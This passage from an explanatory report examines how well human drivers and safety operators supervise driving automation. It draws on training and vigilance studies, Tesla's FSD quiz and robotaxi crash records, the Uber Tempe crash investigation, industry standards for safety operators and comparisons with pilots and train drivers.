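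The effect on takeovers is less clear. In the published paper, DeGuzman and Donmez report that the responsibility group and the untrained group both took over faster than drivers who had learned about limitations. In the thesis on the same experiment, the responsibility group also took over sooner than the untrained drivers. The published result is safer to rely on, and it shows no speed advantage for the responsibility video over no training.

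Training did not measurably improve the outcome either. The three groups were about equally likely to take over, and the smallest gap they left to the vehicle ahead did not differ significantly. Sixteen events ended in a collision, too few to compare the groups on collisions alone. Training therefore improved where drivers looked, but the experiment did not show that it helped them avoid crashes. With 13 or 14 people per group, it could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

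The groups also did not differ significantly on a test of their knowledge of the car's limits. Drivers who had learned about their responsibility changed how they glanced without measurably learning more about the car. This suggests that a course should be judged by what drivers do afterwards rather than by a written test.

Two features of the experiment complicate the comparison. Before the measured drives, all participants experienced two emergency stops by a vehicle ahead, one of which the car could not handle alone. The "untrained" group had therefore already experienced a failure, which the Berlin experiments suggest is a useful form of training. The monitor also failed, on average, to show the visual alert in 39% of the cases that called for one. A more reliable monitor might have shortened the untrained drivers' glances, leaving less for the video to improve.

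### How long training lasts

The drivers in that experiment drove soon after watching the videos, so it did not test whether they would still keep their glances short a month later. An earlier online study in DeGuzman's thesis followed 63 people for at least four weeks. They watched earlier versions of the two videos and judged from dashboard-camera clips when they would take over. People with no experience of the technology became better at telling which clips required them to take over, and were still better at the follow-up. Existing users did not improve significantly.

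That is encouraging for new owners, but judging a clip is much easier than supervising a car, because a driver has to notice without being asked that they may need to act. Some participants also drew the wrong lesson. Afterwards, 31% said they intended to do fewer distracting things while using the automation, but 15% said they were now more likely to do them, and a few experienced users thought the car would let them text briefly.

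The video about limitations also made people more likely to say that the car would fail, even in situations it could handle. This caution had faded by the follow-up. Two people without experience had decided not to use the technology because they saw too many limitations and little benefit. Companies that want to sell automation have a reason to avoid that result, but it may be a good one for people who would supervise badly.

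Experience does little to refresh what drivers have learned. In the weeks between the sessions, only three participants encountered any of the limitations they had been taught, and only one intervened in anticipation of a limitation. DeGuzman cites research in which drivers forgot the limitations they never encountered. If so, drivers forget their training faster when the software is better, because they get fewer reminders of what can go wrong. Software updates can also make a remembered limitation out of date.

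A short message about responsibility is easier to remember and does not go out of date. But it mainly affects whether drivers watch the road, and gives them little information about how to recognize an error.

### The quiz for Tesla drivers in Europe

European regulators have made brief training compulsory. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to educate drivers so that they do not misunderstand or overestimate the system. When the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, drivers there had to complete a tutorial and quiz before first using it, according to The Next Web (2026).

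The tutorial explains the controls and how to tell whether FSD is on. According to Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*, the quiz has two questions. Drivers must select the image in which FSD is active, then answer whether they are responsible for safe operation while it is active.

The first question addresses a real danger, since a driver who wrongly thinks the automation is on may let go of the wheel and leave the car unsteered. The second resembles the message that shortened drivers' glances in the Toronto simulator, but those drivers watched an eight-minute video with examples, while Tesla's question takes a few seconds. A driver who answers it correctly may still fail to notice when the car runs a red light. The quiz is also probably too easy to exclude anyone, so it works as a reminder rather than a way to select drivers.

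No one has published a comparison of European Tesla drivers with and without the tutorial. RDW said after a parliamentary debate in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with FSD "without any relevant incidents". It attributed the system's safety to strict monitoring of the driver and did not mention the quiz. The distance averages only about 600 kilometres per car, so most owners were still new to the system, and their record is weak evidence of how they will supervise it after a year.

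### Predicting who will stay alert

Psychologists have tried to predict who will stay alert while watching a screen from many single measures, including sharpness of the senses, aptitude, sex, age and personality. These measures have not worked well for selecting people. Some studies have found that absent-minded people do worse on vigilance tasks and that optimists do better than pessimists, but individuals' scores overlap a great deal between such groups.

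The most promising approach combines several measures taken while people do demanding work. In *Selection For Vigilance Assignments*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2011) gave people a short battery of difficult tasks. They measured how fast blood flowed in the brain and asked people how they felt. Together these measures predicted how well each person later did on longer tests of sensory and cognitive vigilance.

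The method is based on the theory that watching uses up a limited mental resource. Two of the researchers, Gerald Matthews and Joel Warm, have long studied how ability, personality and the stress of a task combine to affect attention. A demanding task leaves some people engaged and others distressed or worried, and this reaction may be a better predictor of how they will cope with a long watch than a general personality test. The task also resembles the job more closely than the test does, because it shows how people respond to work rather than how they describe themselves.

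However, both the battery and the later tests involved a high workload, while supervising a car on an empty highway often involves very little. If understimulation is the main problem there, people who cope well with hard tasks may not be the ones who resist daydreaming. A result from one laboratory session also cannot show whether the same people will be attentive after six months with a car that rarely makes mistakes.

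Reasoning tests predict detection less well. In the feedback experiments by Robison and colleagues, reasoning scores correlated only weakly with detection. Students' ratings of their own motivation were at least as predictive, but job applicants can easily claim to be motivated.

Other questionnaires try to measure complacency directly. The best known is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), on which people rate how far they trust and rely on everyday automation such as cash machines. A person who trusts machines in general might well check a car less. But complacency also depends heavily on circumstances. In the flight-simulation experiments, people became complacent when they had several tasks to do but not when they only had to monitor, so one person's complacency could vary from day to day. People's initial attitudes to a car also change once they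 have driven it.

### What a selection test could achieve

Even a modest test might be useful to an employer who can reject most applicants. The benefit depends on the test's predictive validity, *r*, which is the correlation between test scores and later performance, and on *i*, the average score of the people accepted. With *i* in standard deviations above the average applicant,

gain in average performance = *r* × *i*.

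If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting them with a test that has a predictive validity of 0.3 therefore raises average performance by 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations.

Turning this into a miss rate requires a further assumption. Suppose the average driver misses 20% of dangerous situations, and that one standard deviation in performance equals one probit unit, meaning one unit on the bell-curve scale used earlier for *z*. A miss rate of 20% lies 0.84 units below the middle of the curve. Moving a driver 0.53 units further out puts the miss rate at

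Φ(−0.84 − 0.53) ≈ 9%,

where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. A driver at the mean of the selected group thus misses fewer than half as many dangerous situations as the average applicant.

| Predictive validity | Applicants accepted | Miss rate at the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 20% |
| 0.3 | Top 90% | 18% |
| 0.3 | Top 50% | 14% |
| 0.3 | Top 10% | 9% |
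| 0.3 | Top 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | Top 10% | 4% |
| 0.7 | Top 10% | 2% |

This would be a large improvement, but drivers would still miss far more than the 2% allowed in the earlier illustration for a car that needs help once in 10,000 miles. To reach 2%, an employer accepting the top 10% of applicants would need a test with a validity of about 0.7. With a validity of 0.3, it could accept only about one applicant in 15,000. If the validity matched the correlations that Robison and colleagues found for reasoning tests (.19 and .25), the top 10% would still miss 10 to 12%.

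The selected group's average miss rate is also higher than 9%, because some people with high scores still supervise badly, and their extra misses outnumber those the best supervisors avoid. Under the same assumptions, the average falls from about 28% for all applicants to about 16% for those accepted. The average is the relevant figure for a fleet because its crashes depend on all its drivers.

The result depends heavily on how much drivers differ. If one standard deviation corresponded to only half a probit unit, a driver at the selected group's mean would miss about 13% instead of 9%. The calculation also assumes that a test given on one day predicts performance months later, and that selected drivers do not relax as they learn to trust the car.

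A car maker can be much less selective than an employer because it wants to sell to nearly everyone. Using a test with a validity of 0.3 to turn away the lowest-scoring 10% of buyers would reduce the miss rate at the mean only from 20% to 18%. The reduction could be larger if those buyers included a few people who were far worse than the rest, which a simple correlation does not capture.

### Driving scores and suspensions

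Tesla has tried selecting drivers from the public. In 2021 it began using a Safety Score to decide which owners could have an early version of FSD for city streets. Cars calculated the score from events such as hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely and collision warnings, and from how often Autopilot had shut itself off after the driver ignored its warnings. Tesla started with owners who had perfect scores, gradually accepted lower ones, and by the end of 2022 had opened the software to everyone in North America who had bought it.

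Most of the score measured how people drove by hand. A gentle driver who keeps a good distance may also be careful with automation, or may happily leave the driving to the car. Only the Autopilot shutdowns measured supervision, and less serious lapses didn't trigger one. Owners also knew the car was scoring them and could behave well until they got access. Without data on how often high and low scorers later missed the system's errors, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the score selected better supervisors.

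Suspending drivers relies on evidence of how they supervise the car in use. Tesla has temporarily withdrawn its automation from drivers who repeatedly ignored attention warnings, and in Europe FSD can impose a temporary lockout, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*. This resembles a trial period at work, in which an employer hires people and then dismisses those who do badly.

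Such a rule could greatly reduce the worst behavior. In the month-long Tesla trial, suspending one volunteer early could have prevented most of the lockouts. But many less serious lapses came from drivers who responded just in time, and a rule based on ignored warnings would never have suspended them.

Drivers who fool the monitoring equipment also avoid suspension. Popa reports that owners have used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves placed in front of the camera. The people most determined to avoid supervising may have clean records. Suspension also leaves dangerous drivers on the road, because they can still drive by hand, though that is safer than sleeping while the car drives.

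### The dispute over older drivers

Tesla's marketing to older people attracts some customers because their driving has got worse. Osmonbekov reports that in March 2026 the company shared a video of an 87-year-old woman trying a Cybertruck and wrote that FSD "can give you back your freedom".

*Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (NPR, 2026) describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old who lives in the mountains outside Denver. After several minor collisions and then, two years before the article, a serious one during a left turn, she realized that her abilities were "not where I wanted them to be". Her son suggested a Tesla, and she now barely touches the wheel or the pedals. She thinks the car drives more safely than she would, and it lets her keep living independently at the end of a steep, winding road.

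An attentive driver at the peak of their abilities may be the wrong comparison for someone like her. If she would otherwise drive by hand, the software could make her safer even if she supervises it imperfectly. The earlier limit of 2% was for a driver who would crash once every 500,000 miles by hand. With the same car, a driver who would crash once every 100,000 miles can miss up to 10% of dangerous situations before the automation makes her less safe. But her declining skills also make it harder for her to catch those situations.

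If the alternative is to stop driving, every crash with FSD is an additional one, and the family has to weigh the risk of a crash against the independence the driver would lose by stopping. People who feel safer may also travel further or on harder roads, which adds crashes even if each mile is safer.

Alexandra Mueller of IIHS told NPR that older drivers might not be ready or able to take control in an emergency. She was concerned about "age-related impairments or decline" rather than age itself. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, said he would not use FSD himself or recommend it to his family. He said it was impressive and improving but could not yet replace a human driver.

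Osmonbekov cites University of Iowa researchers who found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of poorer vision or slower reactions. FSD can help such drivers by stopping at red lights, but if it runs one, the same driver has to see the signal, realize that the car is not stopping, and brake. Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer, argues that Tesla should not market a system that needs a capable supervisor to people who cannot drive safely without it.

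An age limit would be a crude way to select drivers. Age is among the single measures that have predicted vigilance poorly, and some parts of supervision may improve with age while others get worse. Older drivers tend to be distracted less often, so an attentive 80-year-old may notice an error that a 30-year-old on the phone misses, but the older driver may then take longer to respond.

A test of vision, memory and reaction time would be fairer than an age limit. Many American states already require vision tests or more frequent licence renewals for older drivers, but these check whether a person can drive, and a Tesla owner needs only a licence to supervise FSD. A test for supervision would have to show that the person can catch the car's mistakes, for instance by having them take over from failing automation in a simulator. A strict standard would also turn away many people who are not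 old.

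## Professionals who supervise automation

Companies that test automated cars can choose their safety operators, train them for weeks, film them at work and dismiss those who look at their phones. The record of these operators is therefore the closest thing to a combined test of selection, training and monitoring.

Companies that employ safety operators apply several remedies at once and change them as they go, rather than randomly assigning similar people to supervise with and without each one, so their experience is not a controlled test. The work also differs from an owner's, since a safety operator may supervise for most of a shift rather than for 20 minutes on the way home. Test software usually makes more mistakes than software on sale, which gives operators more to catch but also more reason to stay alert. Companies have to report crashes to regulators, but they seldom publish how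 often operators looked away without incident.

### Google's trial with its own employees

Google tried supervised automation on its own staff before most car makers sold it. In autumn 2012 it let employees use modified Lexus SUVs, according to the journalist Matthew Strauss, though other accounts date the trial to 2013. The employees drove to the freeway by hand, merged, and let the car take over while they stayed ready to drive. Waymo (2016), the company that grew out of the project, says they signed forms promising to pay attention and knew cameras were filming them. Google also warned it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

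The employees did not stay attentive despite the promise, the camera and the penalty. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop so he could charge his phone. Others texted or put on makeup. Business Insider reports that Google ended the trial after a few weeks, when one employee fell asleep at about 55 mph. According to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, the company then stopped developing features that required a driver to take over in dangerous situations. It worked instead on cars that need no supervision.

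The trial is better evidence that such lapses happen than of how common they are. Fortune (2016) reports that 140 employees tested Google's car, but Google has not said how many of them misbehaved or for how long. Waymo also has an interest in the story, because it explains why the company's approach differs from Tesla's and Cadillac's. The employees were commuters with other jobs, so they resembled private owners more than safety operators. As far as the published accounts show, the cameras recorded them but did not warn them when they looked away.

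A person's first impression of automation may predict little about their later attitude. One participant, who owned a Porsche and liked driving, told the project's director, Chris Urmson, that the whole idea was "stupid". After some time with the car, he did not want to give it back. Before that, an interviewer looking for people who distrust automation would have picked him.

### The Tempe crash

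Google's decision was about customers, but companies developing driverless cars still needed people to supervise them on public roads. One of these supervisors failed to prevent a crash on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account.

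| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet away | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with a clear view ahead | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking ahead |
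| 0.02 | About to hit the pedestrian at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The software classed the woman in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it calculated that a crash was imminent, it waited one second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. By then it could no longer prevent the crash without exceeding its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert came too late for the operator to act on, so this was in effect a silent failure.

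She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the center console. She looked down there for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

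The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That estimate covers seeing and stopping, but not the kind of hesitation that Volvo's test drivers showed.

Live monitoring would have had a modest effect in the final seconds. A chime after three seconds of looking away, the limit for Euro NCAP's top rating, would have sounded about three seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, the operator had to be braking fully about two seconds before the impact, so she would have had one second to look up, understand and act. A five-second timer like the one in the 2022 Mach-E would have sounded just as she looked up on her own. But either timer would also have gone off earlier in the drive, and a supervisor who received those alerts could have told her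 to stop.

#### Selection and training without oversight

Uber had selected and trained this operator more carefully than any car maker selects and trains its customers. Applicants needed a nearly clean recent driving record. Training lasted at least three weeks and included a closed course where motorized dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. Trainees learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to pass written and driving tests, and then worked with a mentor. The operator had since completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

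That award shows how employers can misjudge supervisors. Uber based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager can see in the office. Even a supervisor who watches television brings the car back undamaged on almost every trip. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, so safe trips were weak evidence that any one operator was paying attention.

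Each of Uber's automated cars had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These cases don't show how common phone use was, because managers checked few recordings and did not choose them at random. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

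Until autumn 2017, a few months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that made logging simpler, it gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person might have spotted a hazard and was also a reminder to the first to do the job. The operator probably would not have watched a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague beside her.

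The crash shows that a person can meet the hiring standard, practice for the hazard involved, know the road well and still spend a third of a drive looking away. It does not show that selection and training are useless, because investigators study the operator who failed and not operators who would have failed without training.

#### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in every car. The one at the wheel had only to watch the road and take over when needed, while the other logged events and helped watch the road. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel had looked away for several seconds, and it sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also cut the driving limit from ten hours, with a compulsory break after four and a half, to four hours per shift, with a break after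 two.

The new shift limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

Changes to the car might have mattered more than changes to its supervisor. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Neither system depended on the operator, who had been watching her phone.

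#### Who was to blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, described this as surprising because the NTSB had accepted research showing that people are poor monitors of automation, yet gave more weight to the operator's poor monitoring than to the company's reliance on it.

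The objection would be stronger if her mind had merely wandered, because starting a television show before setting off is a choice, and most people can avoid it for an hour. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and few people would start a show if they expected to have to steer. The distinction between choosing a distraction and mind-wandering matters for preventing crashes because an employer with a camera can stop phone use more easily than mind-wandering.

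### Current standards for safety operators

In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on choosing, training and overseeing safety operators. AVSC (2019) covers only tests of Level 4 and 5 vehicles and expressly excludes Level 2, so the most detailed advice on supervising automated cars does not apply to Level 2 drivers, who do most of the supervising. SAE International (2020) built the guidance into J3018, its recommended practice for testing prototypes on public roads. Both documents are voluntary.

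The selection criteria are mostly about driving and conduct. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years and have had no serious moving violations in the last three. They should then pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal record check. Interviewers should also look for a "safety mindset", meaning that the candidate is interested in new technology but not naive about its reliability. The criteria don't include a test of sustained attention, which is understandable because psychologists are poor at predicting who will stay vigilant.

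Training is more ambitious. After classroom lessons and practice in ordinary driving, trainees go to a closed course, where instructors make the automation fail and the trainees have to take over. In the Berlin experiments, similar practice with failing automation made people check a machine more. AVSC says instructors should never stage such failures on public roads. It also recommends frequent, random exercises that test trainees' responses and teach them to notice when their attention slips. Refresher courses let them practice skills they rarely need at work.

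AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route and the maturity of the software, but acknowledges that there is no definitive research on how long safety operators can work. Two hours is long compared with the clock tests, where most of the decline came within the first half hour. A company could instead have two qualified people swap seats every 30 minutes, though the one in the passenger seat would rest only partly if also expected to watch the road.

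Operators are not allowed to use personal devices, eat or smoke, and should talk only about matters related to safe operation. These rules remove distractions but also make a quiet drive more monotonous. If understimulation causes lapses, some conversation might help prevent them.

AVSC recommends some form of driver monitoring but lets companies choose between live warnings and periodic review of recordings. Uber nominally had periodic review, but it failed because nobody reviewed the recordings. AVSC recognizes that monitoring may become more important as the software improves and operators wait longer between its errors.

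It recommends crews of at least two people during early testing, when errors are frequent, but the case for a second person may be stronger later, when a lone operator has gone weeks without needing to act.

If two people each miss 14% of dangerous situations and their lapses are independent, both miss the same one only 2% of the time, which is the limit in the earlier illustration. But two people on the same dull road get bored together, and each may rely on the other. If the second catches only half of what the first misses, the pair misses 7%. The second person may also have no brake pedal, and shouting a warning takes some of the available time.

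Outside checks on test drivers are growing. AVSC announced in 2021 that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI chose, trained and oversaw its test drivers. In July 2026 SAE International issued a certificate for safety operators, the *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), for which examiners test candidates' skills. An examination can show that a person knows how to take over, but it is a weaker guide to what they do alone on a route they have driven dozens of times, because candidates know that the examiner is watching.

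### The record of supervised testing

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two more, people vandalized a stopped car. The test car hit something in the remaining two. In one, the only clear case of a missed intervention, it struck a bent post that leaned into its lane. The software should have avoided the post, and the operator did not prevent the collision. In the other, the operator took over and avoided an oncoming vehicle but steered into a parked car.

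#### Tesla's monitored robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 in Model Y cars with a safety monitor on board. By mid-January 2026 the cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and been in 14 reported crashes. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles and compared it with Tesla's own figure for an average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

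Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes in Austin until May 2026, so for months only the company and the regulator could tell what had happened. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) covers all 17 crashes reported by the time of the release. A monitor was present in every crash. Alvarez attributes eight to other road users, such as drivers who ran into a stopped Tesla. In seven the automated car made contact with something, and in two a remote operator was driving.

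| What the automated car hit | Speed |
|---|---|
| Wooden utility pole, while reversing | 1 mph |
| Curb, while reversing into a parking space | 2 mph |
| Parked tow truck, with its mirror | 4 mph |
| Metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot | 6 mph |
| Curb, after uneven pavement punctured a tire | 17 mph |
| Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | 18 mph |
| Dog that ran into an intersection | 27 mph |

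None of these seven was serious, and a monitor could hardly have prevented the puncture or stopped the dog. The other five are more informative. When a car backs toward a pole at walking pace or less, a person who is watching and able to stop it has plenty of time to do so. Tesla does not state in its descriptions whether the monitor was watching, could reach a brake, or tried to intervene. People may also watch less carefully when the risk is a scraped mirror than when it is hitting a child in the road.

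Counting crashes that other drivers caused raises the supervised cars' crash rate, but an average driver's record also includes such crashes. Tesla also had to report contacts at 1 mph, which most drivers would never report. The gap between 57,000 and 229,000 miles therefore does not measure how much worse the robotaxis drove.

#### Separating the software from its supervisor

Even a perfect count of crashes would not show how well the monitors performed, because the crash rate also depends on how often the software errs. The five contacts that a monitor might have prevented amount to about one every 160,000 miles. That rate would be the same whether excellent monitors missed 1% of the software's errors and the car needed help every 1,600 miles, or poor monitors missed half and the car needed help every 80,000 miles.

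To tell them apart, a company would need a count of missed errors as well as caught ones, which the MIT study of Tesla drivers lacked. Many interventions are merely cautious, so the company could simulate what the car would have done without each one.

Removing the monitor offers another way. If the software, streets and traffic stay the same, then

miss rate = supervised crash rate ÷ unsupervised crash rate,

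counting only crashes that a supervisor could have prevented. If cars without a monitor had such a crash every 16,000 miles and cars with one every 160,000, the monitors would be missing 10%.

Tesla has made the change, but not in a way that allows the calculation. It began offering rides without a monitor in a few cars in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised Model Ys in Texas were in two reported incidents from mid-June to mid-July, and that in both another driver hit a stationary Tesla. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, and the US regulator said it was evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*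 (2026). Within about two months Cybercabs had been in eight crashes, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026).

Those counts mean little without the miles driven and the cause of each crash. Even with that information, the comparison would be skewed, because a sensible company removes monitors first where its software works best. Unsupervised cars could then have fewer crashes than supervised ones even if the monitors were catching nearly every software error.

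#### Remote operators

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in both crashes under remote control. In July 2025 a remote operator took over a stopped car, turned it across the street, drove over a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph after the monitor had asked for help with navigation.

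So a person in the car did not prevent a colleague's mistake, even at jogging speed. One plausible reason is that someone who has just called for help assumes the helper is in charge. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes another Model Y crash that Tesla's filings class as a remote-operator collision. A second supervisor is useful only if both people know who is responsible at each moment, and AVSC asks for duties inside the car to be divided this way.

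### Airline pilots and train drivers

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than safety operators have, and airline crashes are extremely rare, which is the best argument that trained people can supervise automation reliably. But pilots' minds wander too. In a 2014 simulator experiment, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler interrupted pilots to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots used some of the freed attention to think ahead about the flight. When the flight was going to plan and they had nothing to do, they also thought more about things unrelated to flying. Casner and Schooler found in a 2015 study that pilots missed things they were supposed to monitor when they were daydreaming, talking or busy with other flight duties.

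Aviation safety does not depend on pilots paying unbroken attention. A cruising airliner is usually far from anything it could hit, so a pilot whose mind has drifted for 20 seconds can often recover without harm. A second pilot is assigned to check the first. Airlines also regularly retrain and test crews in simulators, where instructors stage failures that a pilot may never meet in service.

Extra time and extra people do not always prevent lapses in monitoring. The NTSB lists the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* among its examples of automation complacency. The ship lost its satellite position signal soon after leaving Bermuda, and its autopilot began steering by an estimated position. Officers on successive watches failed to notice for more than a day, until the ship ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Every watch relied on the same display, although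 the officers had ample time to check other instruments.

Train drivers more often work alone, so railways use machines to check on them. A vigilance device requires the driver to press a button or pedal at intervals, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It works well when the driver has collapsed, but it is a poorer test of attention because a driver can learn to respond by habit, without thinking about the line ahead. Tesla owners who learned to silence a reminder by nudging the wheel found the same weakness. Many railways therefore also have equipment that automatically stops a train if it passes a red signal. Such equipment is easier to build for trains than for cars, because a train cannot steer around an obstacle or swerve into another lane.

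AVSC lists the federal limits on working hours in these jobs as models for companies that test automated vehicles. Private drivers have few comparable limits or other safeguards.

| | Airline pilot | Train driver | Safety operator (AVSC) | Owner of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time to respond | Often minutes in cruise | Varies, with automatic braking on many lines | Seconds | Seconds |
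| Second person | Yes | Often not | In early testing | Only by chance |
| Limit on hours | 8 or 9 hours of flying | 12 hours in any 24 | Set by the company, with a break every 2 hours | None |
| Repeated checks of skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specific to automation |

Car makers could copy some of these practices. A car could turn off its automation after two hours and keep it off until the driver has taken a break, and owners could repeat a short course each year. A passenger is a poor substitute for a second pilot because the passenger has no training and no controls.

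Time to react is the hardest thing to give a supervisor, and safety operators lack it as much as owners do. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave its operators more time by cutting its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. If a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a supervisor at 45 mph has about half a second before the brakes must take effect to stop the car in time. At 25 mph, the supervisor has 2.8 seconds. A testing company can accept the lower speed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, but people buy hands-free systems largely to use them at highway speed.

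## Crash investigations

Uber could have watched its Tempe operator's recordings, but private owners have no employer to check how they supervise their cars. The fullest accounts of how these owners fail come from two US agencies. The NTSB investigates a few crashes in depth and recommends changes, while NHTSA looks for defects and can order recalls.

Crash investigations can establish how a crash happened. From a car's stored data, photographs and phone records, investigators can often work out what the driver was looking at in the last seconds, what the sensors had detected, and whether anyone braked. They can then ask which warning would have come in time. They cannot work out how often supervision fails, because they don't investigate cases where a driver looked up, saw a stopped car and steered around it.

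A feature common to nearly every crash is hard to interpret without knowing how common it is in ordinary driving. Suppose drivers were looking away from the road in nine out of ten investigated crashes. If drivers using automation look away 25% of the time, a crash is 27 times as likely at a moment when they are looking away as at a moment when they are not: (0.9 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.75) = 27. If they look away 90% of the time, a crash is equally likely either way. Crash files show how often drivers were looking away when they crashed, but data on how often they look away in general has to come from cameras in ordinary cars.

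### Four Tesla crashes

Before the BlueCruise cases, the NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, which at the time checked for steering torque. NTSB chair Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles* that overreliance on automation played a role in all four.

The first crash was in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Model S hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip. According to the NTSB, the sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total, about 1% of that time, yet Autopilot kept steering. Automotive Fleet reports that the driver seems to have been distracted for at least seven seconds before the impact.

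NHTSA was deciding whether the car was defective. It found no trend that pointed to a safety defect and closed its investigation, noting that Tesla had since added a lockout for drivers who ignored the alerts. The NTSB, which wanted to know why nobody had braked, asked six manufacturers to find a better measure of driver engagement than torque.

A Tesla ran into a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, in January 2018. Another drove under a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, much as in the Williston crash. Investigators inferred that drivers were disengaged from their failure to respond to obvious hazards that an attentive person would have had time to avoid. Steering-wheel torque data add little to that evidence. The Delray Beach driver switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash, so a 15-second timer like the one in Ford's hands-required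 mode would not have run out.

The Mountain View crash of March 2018 is the clearest case of deliberate misuse. A Model X steered into a highway barrier, killing its driver, who had been playing a game on his phone during the drive. A driver can hold a phone in one hand and rest the other on the wheel, so even a system whose torque sensor always detected a hand on the wheel could have registered him as attentive.

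### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. It also set out to assess how Tesla monitored drivers and enforced their attention. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2022.

Long Tail Pipe's blog post *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) summarises the agency's findings at that stage. The emergency scene was visible for about eight seconds before the crash, long enough for a car at 70 mph to cover 250 metres. The drivers took no action, although they had their hands on the wheel and the car registered them as engaged. Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, too late to warn them.

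So drivers could pass the car's attention check while heading for a fire engine with its lights flashing. The torque readings don't show whether they were looking away, daydreaming, or, like many of Volvo's test drivers, watching and expecting the car to stop. A gaze camera would have helped only if they were looking away.

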